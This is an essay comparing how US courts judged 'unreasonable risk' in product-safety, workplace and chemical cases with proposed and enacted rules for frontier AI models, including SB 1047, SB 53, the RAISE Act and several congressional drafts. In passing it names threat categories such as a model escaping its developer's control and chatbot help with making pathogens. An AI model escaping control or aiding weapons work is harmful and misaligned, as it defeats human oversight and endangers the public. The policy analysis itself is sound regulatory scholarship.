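The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned the pitman arm, a part that carries movement from the steering wheel towards the front wheels. On 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, this part could snap. The cars had covered some 24 billion miles with no documented death or injury from the defect. But GM had sold 26,424 replacement pitman arms for them, about six times as many as for the models just before or after. Some had snapped while people were driving, and a driver loses control of the steering when that happens. The majority held that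 these undisputed facts were enough to prove an unreasonable risk of accidents.

GM had tried to show that the danger was negligible. Its expert, Alan Tetelman, found that two of the 64 confirmed failures in the company's files had led to accidents, and he expected about 250 more failures before the last of the cars wore out. He predicted one incapacitating injury, one lesser injury and less than a 1 percent chance of a death.

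Judge Leventhal, dissenting in part, would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless, but he thought this analysis could not prove it. Sales of spare parts implied thousands of failures. The 64 complaints were a tiny sample of these, and GM had not tried to show that they were typical. He expected the manufacturer to gather better data because it had access to the dealers and customers. If the case had come up when the cars were new, he wrote, proof of the defect would have been enough "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". His reasoning is nearly the reverse of that in *Clever Idea*, where an absence of complaints counted in the manufacturers' favour.

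The second case was *United States v. General Motors (Defective Quadrajet Carburetors)* (1976), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A plug in the carburettor could come loose and spill petrol, which might catch fire. The judge ruled that the government did not have to prove that a collision or death had occurred or would occur. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit took what it called a "commonsense" approach to the term "unreasonable risk".

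These cases offer a regulator only limited help. Only the Cadillacs lacked a record of injuries, and even their steering arms had broken thousands of times. The carburettor plugs had started at least 70 engine fires, and the court found it undisputed that they had caused injury. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit stressed the value of such physical evidence, contrasting the piles of broken parts in earlier cases with the government's circumstantial evidence. The Fifth Circuit had pointed to another difference, that the remedy in the earlier cases promised to remove the danger entirely, as a new steering arm does. Most proposed safeguards for frontier models are closer to the warning sign, since they would stop some misuse or failures and miss others.

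### Can severity make up for missing evidence?

To defend a safety standard in these cases, the CPSC had to show that the hazard was real, estimate its likelihood, and prove that the remedy would work. Greater severity mainly lowers the likelihood required. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent half of all billion-dollar disasters of some kind. It passes the balancing test if the chance of such a disaster is at least 1 in 500 a year. For a ten-billion-dollar disaster, 1 in 5,000 is enough. The required likelihood never reaches zero, and the regulator still has to support its estimate.

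Severity cannot show that a hazard is real. Otherwise, anyone could justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a tiny probability. The First Circuit could be strict about evidence without risking much harm. It noted that the CPSC was free to adopt the match tests again if it found the missing evidence, and waiting would probably lead to only a few burns. If the hazard is a catastrophe, the missing evidence might not exist until the catastrophe happens.

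For a frontier model, the closest equivalent to the broken steering arm would be a demonstrated dangerous ability, or dangerous behaviour that caused no serious harm. An expert's fear of behaviour that no one has seen would be more like the reappearing flame. A judge could plausibly accept the first kind of evidence and reject the second, even if the feared harm was equally large.

Severe potential harm can make it harder for a regulator to defend its chosen remedy. The *Aqua Slide* majority said that expert speculation was particularly inadequate where lives were at stake, because children would be at greater risk of drowning in deeper water if the chain failed. An AI safeguard that created a new danger would face the same objection.

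A regulator of frontier AI models would have one advantage over the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The *Aqua Slide* majority thought that a risk might be reasonable if consumers understood it and chose to take it. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone killed by a pathogen that a stranger made with a chatbot's help, because the victim never chose to take the risk.

The CPSC's burden is heavier now than it was in most of these cases. In 1978 the Fifth Circuit said the agency did not need an elaborate cost-benefit analysis. The 1981 amendments required the agency to make findings on costs and on the least burdensome requirement. In 1983 the same court overturned a ban on formaldehyde insulation, partly because it distrusted the estimate of cancer risk.

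### Recent rulings

Courts have not relaxed these demands in recent appeals. In September 2023 the D.C. Circuit vacated a CPSC rule on window coverings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had filed a brief against the rule, says in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023) that the rule had overridden an effective voluntary standard.

The CPSC won a more recent case. Heroes Technology (2025), which trades as Snuggle Me Organic, asked the same court to strike down the agency's 2024 standard for infant support cushions, calling it unmoored from the facts in the record. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld the standard, ruling that it was within the agency's authority and neither arbitrary nor capricious. But the CPSC had issued the standard under the 2008 law on durable nursery products, which exempts such standards from the findings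 the agency must ordinarily make. A standard without that exemption would still have to meet the requirements of the older cases.

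## Laboratory evidence and the power to order tests

Cancer can appear decades after the exposure that caused it, and doctors usually cannot identify that exposure. Thousands of people may therefore breathe in a new carcinogen before any injury is linked to it. Regulators who want to act sooner have to rely on animal experiments and studies of workers. Davis's *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* (1985) describes the weaknesses of both. Toxicologists know what dose they gave their animals, but not whether people would react in the same way. Epidemiologists study people, but can rarely find out how much of a substance each person took in. To estimate the risk at everyday doses, an agency also needs a mathematical model, and judges have disagreed about how far to trust such models.

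### The ban on formaldehyde foam

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers mixed the foam on site and pumped it into the walls, where it hardened and gave off formaldehyde gas. Residents complained of stinging eyes, coughs and headaches. While the agency was investigating, the industry told it that a laboratory funded mainly by chemical companies had found nasal cancer in rats that breathed formaldehyde.

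The agency got from the rats to a human risk in four steps, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983):

1. Researchers exposed 240 rats to an average of 14.3 parts of formaldehyde per million parts of air (ppm), six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal tumours.
2. A panel of sixteen government scientists judged the study valid and concluded that regulators should presume a cancer risk to humans.
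3. The CPSC gathered measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam. Levels fell over time and averaged 0.08 ppm over the first nine years, against 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without it.
4. A computer model called Global 79 converted the rats' cancer rate into a risk for residents. For someone who spent 16 hours a day in such a home for nine years, it gave an added risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

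*Formaldehyde Science*, a history of the research (Putnam and Graham 1993), gives the top of that range as 1.8 extra cancers per 10,000 homes. If all the cancers were fatal, and preventing a death is worth the CPSC's current $13 million, keeping the foam out of a home would be worth between $0 and about $2,300 in cancers prevented, depending on where in the range the risk fell.

The rats had breathed about 180 times as much formaldehyde as the average home contained. Researchers had also tested lower doses:

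| Formaldehyde (ppm) | Rats at risk | Rats with nasal tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 208 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 210 | 0 |
| 5.6 | 210 | 2 |
| 14.3 | 206 | 103 |

These figures come from Putnam and Graham, who count 206 rats at the highest dose instead of 240 because they exclude those no longer in the study when the first tumours appeared. If the risk had been proportional to the dose, about 41 rats would have developed tumours at 5.6 ppm, but only two did. So the risk fell much faster than the dose. The experiment could not measure the risk at 0.08 ppm, so any estimate for that dose depended on the model used to extrapolate.

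### Why the ban fell

The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in 1983. Its main objection was to how the homes had been selected. In 827 of the 1,164, or 71 percent, the occupants had already complained about the foam. The CPSC wanted to know the risk in an average home but had never measured a random sample, and it did not explain why. It also cited laboratory tests, but these covered only nine foam panels, which had spent nine to twelve months under black plastic in an open carport. The judges thought these conditions resembled a house without heating or air conditioning. The home and laboratory results were similar, but the court did not think this made either of them reliable.

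A Canadian study cited in the opinion suggests how much the choice of homes can matter. Foam homes that had been the subject of inquiries averaged 0.054 ppm, randomly chosen foam homes 0.040, and homes without foam 0.034. On those figures, the foam appeared to add 0.020 ppm in the first group but only 0.006 in the second. The CPSC fairly objected that the study did not account for the age of the foam, but it had no random sample of its own.

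The judges also thought a single experiment on 240 rats was too little data for a precise estimate. They said twenty more or twenty fewer tumours would have changed the predicted risk drastically. That seems overstated. If the estimate had moved in proportion to the number of tumours, 51 in a million would have become about 41 or 61, a small change compared with the uncertainty of extrapolating from a dose 180 times higher.

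The CPSC had conceded that the ban needed both findings, on cancer and on irritation, so the court could have stopped there, but it also said that the irritation finding was inadequate. The judges agreed that the complaints pointed to a real problem. Some families had moved out, and in several cases doctors had linked the symptoms to formaldehyde. However, nobody knew what share of residents would fall ill. A scientific committee had concluded that somewhat less than 20 percent of healthy adults might react at 0.25 ppm, but that concentration was about three times the average level in the homes, and the committee had not said how bad the reaction would be. The Fifth Circuit called the finding "worth exactly nothing" for this purpose.

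The court held that an agency must predict how likely an injury is, "at least in general terms", before it can call the risk unreasonable. This follows from the balancing test, which multiplies the severity of an injury by its likelihood. A rough figure might have been enough, but it had to apply to the levels people were actually breathing. The judges complained that they could not review phrases such as "up to 51 in a million", since the true risk could lie anywhere below that limit.

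In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in humans, mainly because of studies of workers. The CPSC was therefore right to suspect the chemical, but this does not show that the foam released enough of it to justify a ban.

### What a null result can rule out

The industry also relied on eleven studies covering a total of 10,000 people who had worked with formaldehyde. No study had found a statistically significant increase in cancer. The CPSC replied that the studies were too small, and the judges agreed that 10,000 workers were probably too few to reveal a risk of 51 in a million.

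Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.51, so even if the risk were real, the studies would be expected to contain only about half an extra case. The chance of no extra cases would be 60 percent.

The upper limit used for the party horns, roughly three divided by the number of trials, comes from a short calculation. Suppose each person independently has a probability *p* of developing a disease that is otherwise almost unknown. The chance that none of *n* people develops it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, because any higher risk would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty:

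**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So:

**p ≈ 3/n**

If none of the 10,000 workers had developed nasal cancer, the upper bound on the risk would be 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. That is about six times the highest risk the CPSC predicted, 51 in a million. Ruling out a risk that small would require no cases among about 59,000 people.

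None of the 210 rats that breathed 2 ppm developed tumours, which puts the upper bound on the risk at that dose at about 1 in 70. If the true risk had been 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no tumours would still have been 81 percent. An agency would need about 3,000 rats without tumours to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, so toxicologists test high doses and use the results to estimate the risk at lower ones.

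Even with a large sample, the rule assumes that the cases are independent, so testing the same rat 3,000 times would not count as 3,000 cases. It also assumes that the people or animals studied faced the same danger as the people the regulator wants to protect. The worker studies did not properly account for how much formaldehyde each person had breathed, or for how long. And the rule does not work for common diseases such as lung cancer, where researchers have to look for more cases than normal. The same arithmetic and assumptions apply to tests of frontier models that find no dangerous behaviour.

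### Significant risk at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets exposure limits for US workplaces, has had to make similar estimates. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about its effects at 10 ppm. OSHA followed its general policy of presuming that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and setting the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet, and did not try to estimate the risk at 10 ppm.

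In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show it was at least more likely than not that the existing limit left a significant risk. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour was. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or wait for deaths, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

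The Court's decision left OSHA considerable discretion. An industry witness had estimated that benzene at then-current levels would kill at most two out of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers. OSHA might have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate without offering its own.

Only three of the nine justices signed the part of the opinion that contains the two examples. But OSHA afterwards treated a risk of one in a thousand as a level at which it had to act, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Union, UAW v. Pendergrass* (1989). OSHA had turned an illustration into something close to a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself.

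OSHA did much better with ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments. In 1984 it cut the limit from 50 ppm to 1 ppm, relying on a model based on rat data that assumed risk was proportional to dose, with no safe level. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986), although nearly every study behind it had a flaw. A virus had infected the rats in the main experiment. Researchers had found three cases of leukaemia, against an expected 0.2, among 230 workers at a Swedish factory, but the workers had also been exposed to another chemical. OSHA admitted these problems and explained why it thought the results were still useful.

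The manufacturers and hospitals challenged the studies one at a time. The D.C. Circuit replied that scientific evidence is cumulative, and that OSHA needed only enough evidence to reach a reasonable conclusion. It cited *Gulf South* as a case in which a court rejected a single study contradicted by significant evidence.

The two laws also differ. Under its statute, OSHA must use the "best available evidence", which judges have read as permission to act on incomplete science, while the provisions that the Fifth Circuit was applying gave the CPSC no such instruction. OSHA also needed little extrapolation to show that the old limit for ethylene oxide was dangerous, because the rats had breathed 10, 33 and 100 ppm at a time when workers could legally breathe 50. Test results for a frontier model are similarly strong evidence if the test conditions resemble real use, but results from an artificial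 setting are easier to dispute.

In 1989, trade unions argued before the D.C. Circuit that OSHA's new workplace limit for formaldehyde, 1 ppm, was too weak. Depending on the assumptions, the rat experiment gave a lifetime cancer risk at that level of anywhere from 0.0056 to 2.64 per thousand. OSHA had put most weight on the low estimates and concluded that the remaining risk was insignificant. But it had also accepted evidence that formaldehyde and wood dust were more dangerous in combination, which pointed towards the high estimates. The court sent the decision back for a better explanation, and in 1992 OSHA lowered the limit to 0.75 ppm.

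One court thought the experiment too weak to support a ban, and another thought OSHA had not taken its more alarming implications seriously enough. The rulings are compatible, because in each case the agency lost for failing to justify the step from the data to its conclusion. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later took account of how much formaldehyde reached the DNA in the nose, and its upper estimate of the risk fell about sixfold using data from rats and fiftyfold using data from monkeys, according to Putnam and Graham.

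### Ordering tests before restricting a chemical

If a regulator needs evidence to write a rule, and only the manufacturer can easily produce it, the manufacturer has little reason to do so. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 addressed this by setting two levels of proof. The EPA could restrict a chemical if it found that the chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. It could order companies to run and pay for tests if the chemical "may present" such a risk, existing data were insufficient, and testing was necessary to supply the missing data.

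In 1986 the EPA ordered tests of 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that factories use to make other chemicals. The agency had studies suggesting that the acid harmed animals' livers and unborn young, and that chemicals with a similar structure caused cancer. About 400 workers handled the acid, and the EPA thought some would occasionally get it on their skin. Manufacturers answered that workers wore gloves. They argued that the EPA needed direct evidence of exposure and had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not.

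The D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988) rejected both arguments. The EPA needed a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting that people came into contact with the acid and that the amount could create an unreasonable risk. It could infer contact from how factories used the acid, without finding a worker who had touched it. A single exposure could justify testing if there was reason to think one dose might do harm. The court pointed out that the manufacturers' reading would defeat the law's purpose, because an agency that could already show a probable risk could regulate without asking for tests.

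Test orders are also subject to the substantial evidence standard, but in *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), a case about four industrial gases, the Third Circuit looked for evidence of "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". Scientific curiosity alone would not meet this lower bar. The manufacturers argued that the tests should be cancelled because of gaps in the science, but the court thought those gaps were a reason to run the tests. The EPA estimated that the tests would cost $4.8 million to $6.2 million, or about three cents per pound of product.

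The EPA might find the 1988 D.C. Circuit case harder to win today. The judges found the words "may present" ambiguous and accepted the EPA's interpretation because it was reasonable. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They would probably still see a difference between "may present" and "presents", but a legislature writing a new law would be wise to define the lower standard itself.

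### Asbestos and the least burdensome rule

Test results did not make it easy to restrict a chemical. The clearest example is asbestos, which was hard to restrict despite its enormous record of injuries. In 1989 the EPA issued a rule that would have banned about 94 percent of asbestos products in three stages. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down most of it. The Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" means of protecting people adequately, and the court held that the EPA had chosen a ban without properly considering milder options. Wecker (1994), in *A Hard Look at A Soft Analysis*, argued that the ruling restricted the EPA's ability to regulate any toxic substance under the Act.

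Wecker also noted that the ban still applied to six categories, including new uses, meaning asbestos products that nobody had yet made or sold. The EPA could therefore stop a product with no injury record of its own, because the danger of asbestos was already well established. Wecker thought the ban had probably also hastened the move to substitutes, even though the court had struck most of it down.

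In 2016 Congress amended the Act, removing the "least burdensome" requirement and telling the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The EPA considers costs afterwards, when it chooses what to do about the risk. Congress also let the agency require tests by issuing an order, which is quicker than writing a rule. In 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile asbestos, the only type still imported into the United States.

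As a result, "unreasonable risk" no longer means the same thing in chemical law as in consumer product law, where the burden of a remedy is part of the definition. This helps in practice because an agency can establish that a danger is serious before it argues about the price of each possible response. But it still has to show the danger, so the change would not have saved the formaldehyde ban.

### A two-tier rule for frontier models

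A similar law for frontier models could let a regulator order tests on reasonable suspicion but require stronger evidence before the regulator restricted a model. A chemical's risk depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people. The nearest equivalents for a model are what it can do and who can get it to do those things.

If an earlier model had given useful help with a step in making a pathogen, a regulator could argue that a more capable successor might do the same, much as the EPA argued from chemicals with a similar structure. The developer might reply that its safeguards block such requests, an argument similar to the one about gloves. Under the 1988 standard, this reply would defeat a test order only if it showed that the danger was no more than theoretical. The regulator would not have to find a user who had already bypassed the safeguards.

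Test orders would also be easier to justify on cost. A few million dollars for testing is a small expense for a company that spends more than $100 million to train a model. The developer already has the model, the computers and the staff, so it can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than the government could.

Speed would be a bigger problem. The EPA gave manufacturers up to 18 months to finish testing 2-ethylhexanoic acid. In that time a developer might release several new models, and the results could describe one that few people still used. A workable order would probably have to cover a developer's successive models or take effect before training ended. The chemical law also allowed companies to keep selling the acid during the tests. With a frontier model, much of the danger could arise in those months, especially if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers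 needed to run a copy. A legislature could require developers to finish the tests before release. That would impose a temporary restriction based on the lower standard of proof, which would be easier to defend if the delay were short.

Using test results to justify a lasting restriction would be harder. OSHA could set a limit for ethylene oxide because toxicologists had a curve linking dose to tumours, though they disagreed about its shape at low doses. Researchers have no comparable curve linking a model's test scores to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Without one, a regulator that had to meet the *Gulf South* standard could show that a model had a dangerous ability and still lose in court because it couldn't estimate the likelihood of harm.

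A legislature could avoid this by tying the restriction to the ability itself, or by making the developer prove that the model is safe. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court noted that Congress had sometimes put the burden of proof on the party opposing a rule on toxic substances. A developer with that burden would have the same trouble estimating the likelihood of harm as the regulator, and a model could stay off the market because neither side knew how dangerous it was.

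## Safety standards written into frontier AI laws and proposals

The first US bills on frontier models borrowed the phrase "unreasonable risk", which is central to product safety law. Legislators in California and New York tried to ban the release of any model that posed such a risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's ban, and New York repealed its ban about three months after the governor signed it. The remaining state laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own safety rules. By late 2026, members of Congress, a committee of British MPs and some AI companies were calling for governments to test models or set the limits themselves.

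### Banning unreasonable risk

California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained.

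The bill would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. It would also have allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, but only if the violation had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

To block a release in advance, the attorney general would have had to convince a judge that the risk was unreasonable before any injuries had occurred. In some ways this would have been easier than defending a CPSC rule, because the bill did not require findings on costs or proof that a milder measure would fall short. But a judge applying the usual balancing test would still have needed a rough estimate of how likely harm was, and would have had to decide which burden to weigh against that likelihood.

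Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. If a $5 million filter would remove the risk, releasing the model without the filter is clearly unreasonable. If no such filter exists, the only remedy is to withhold the model, which might cost the developer and its customers billions. A judge could then find the same risk reasonable and allow the release because nobody knew how to make the model safe. Legislators presumably wanted the lack of a safeguard to count against release.

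Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of how they were used, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contained a similar ban when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. She signed an amended version without the ban on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* sets out the main changes:

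| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Illegal if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No equivalent ban |
| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Companies covered | Those spending over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Those with yearly revenue over $500 million, for the main duties |
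| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed to sign the original RAISE Act only if lawmakers amended it the following year. Most of the amendments copied California's newer law, SB 53, which gave two of the largest state economies nearly the same rules when Congress had passed none. The White House was also urging Congress to override state AI laws. The act's ban on deploying frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk was therefore removed mainly to make the state laws uniform, and no court ever had to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk.

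### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires each large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" and to comply with it. The framework must explain:

- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- what it does to reduce the risk;
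- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects its models from theft and responds to serious incidents.

The developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same basic requirements but in most cases gives developers less time to report serious incidents.

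Both laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the scale shown in the right-hand column of the table. They use this definition to determine what developers must write about. A developer can release a model that poses such a risk without breaking either law, as long as it has followed its framework and told the truth.

The thresholds can therefore differ widely. One company might add safeguards as soon as a model gives useful help with any step in making a pathogen, while another might wait until a model can guide a beginner through every step. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. A company that wrote that it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, and kept to that limit, would probably not violate SB 53. However, the attorney general could fine a company up to $1 million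 for breaking a stricter promise.

This resembles the voluntary standards in consumer product law, except that an AI developer writes its framework alone instead of on a committee with competitors and consumer groups. The law makes that framework binding, which most companies would not do on their own, but this also gives developers a reason to promise less.

New York's version is easier to expand because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, including further reporting requirements. California's agency has no comparable power. The New York office probably could not use this power to restore a ban that the legislature had just removed.

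Illinois also has a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify*, a study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

### Acceptable risk in the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but the Act binds them either way, and the European Commission can fine companies that neglect their duties.

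A company that signs the code has to decide explicitly whether each systemic risk is acceptable:

1. It divides the risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable.
3. It adds a safety margin, because tests may miss an ability and safeguards may weaken.
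4. It goes ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.

The fourth step, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, is the most important. California requires a company to say how it makes this decision. The code also requires the company to stop if it decides the risk is unacceptable, but sets no numerical limit like OSHA's one-in-a-thousand level for workplace dangers.

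Companies have adopted the code's vocabulary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination" and sets tiers for cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" based on critical capability levels, its name for the abilities that call for the most rigorous safeguards. In April 2026 it added another category, tracked capability levels, in some domains. All of these are capability thresholds, which can be set without estimating how often a catastrophe would happen, but someone still has to judge that a model just below the threshold is safe enough.

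A framework can also formally satisfy the rules and still be weak. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a template that companies can adapt, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. METR's staff warned that they did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and would not recommend it if regulation did not require something similar.

### Asking governments to set the limit

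In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The first was that nobody had defined the harms and levels of risk that the country would accept. The MPs objected to leaving this decision to companies. They thought the government should make it, advised by scientists and answerable to Parliament.

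The UK government's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but it depends on companies' cooperation. The MPs pointed out that it cannot insist on seeing a model before release, or act when its own assessment is more worrying than the developer's. They wanted developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm, and listed the lack of any power to halt a release as another gap. A defined limit would have little effect without that power, and it would be hard to use the power fairly if companies did not know the limit in advance.

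*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from the same month, suggests that the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks, to check that each model's safeguards matched its hazard level.

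The proposal is modeled on the rules for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities by how far the damage could spread if radioactive material escaped, before accounting for most of the equipment meant to contain it. The safeguards depend on that classification, so officials can set them without first estimating the yearly chance of an accident. This is an advantage for frontier AI, where likelihood is the hardest thing to estimate. A similar scale would avoid the objection that defeated the formaldehyde ban.

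But nuclear officials can weigh the plutonium in a building and calculate the radiation dose it would give to people nearby. A model's hazard depends on abilities that testers may not have discovered, and on how people combine it with other tools. The proposal would also need a rule for how much protection is enough at each level. Nuclear engineers decide this partly from decades of data on valves, pumps and earthquakes.

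Some companies also support compulsory measures. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls on governments to require testing by government experts before anyone releases a model that advances the frontier. Governments would also set safety and robustness standards and place graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. Microsoft wants legislators to create further powers in advance. Officials would first ask for information or extra safeguards, and could then restrict access to computing power.

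Microsoft's plan separates testing from restriction, much as chemical law does, so the testing requirement would be easier to defend. The plan is less specific about the score a model needs to pass. It proposes that governments build on emerging industry practices but keep the final decision. That would save time, but it could also make the companies' own thresholds law.

### Bills in Congress

Developers have made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Congress has several competing drafts of a binding law. The drafts differ most in what would justify blocking a model.

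An early version of the FRONTIER Act relied mostly on disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it in July 2026 with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have required risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

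Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

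The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft would make its standard much narrower than SB 53's, which refers to a foreseeable and material risk that could lie years ahead. Someone who used a chatbot to learn how to grow a pathogen might need a long time to obtain equipment and make it work, so evaluators could show that the model made an attack much more likely and still be unable to call the attack imminent. Consumer product law reserves this kind of test for emergency seizures, but Anthropic's draft would apply it to every decision to block a model.

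Anthropic said that the draft contained sensible policies it had been advocating since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. A narrow test has the advantage of giving officials less scope to block a model for political reasons. Requiring clear evidence and published reasons could also limit that scope, without making officials wait until a disaster was close.

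According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three newer bills would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates the model | What the developer must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government |
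| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standard |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so uncertainty about the model could keep it off the market. Under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, developers could release a model unless the government acted to stop them, so uncertainty would tend to favour the developer. The same test results could therefore lead to opposite outcomes under the two bills.

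The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a safety standard in the ordinary sense. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

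They also think the bill's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to take effect. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, those provisions would start in January 2029, and officials would have to write standards for models that did not exist when Congress voted.

The evidence a regulator would need under any of these bills depends partly on what Congress requires it to show before acting, which gets less attention than the power to block. If Congress left out the special findings it imposed on the CPSC in 1981, courts would probably ask only whether a decision was arbitrary or capricious, the test that the infant cushion standard survived. If developers persuaded Congress to add a cost-benefit requirement, officials would again need to estimate how often catastrophes happen.

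### Liability as the alternative

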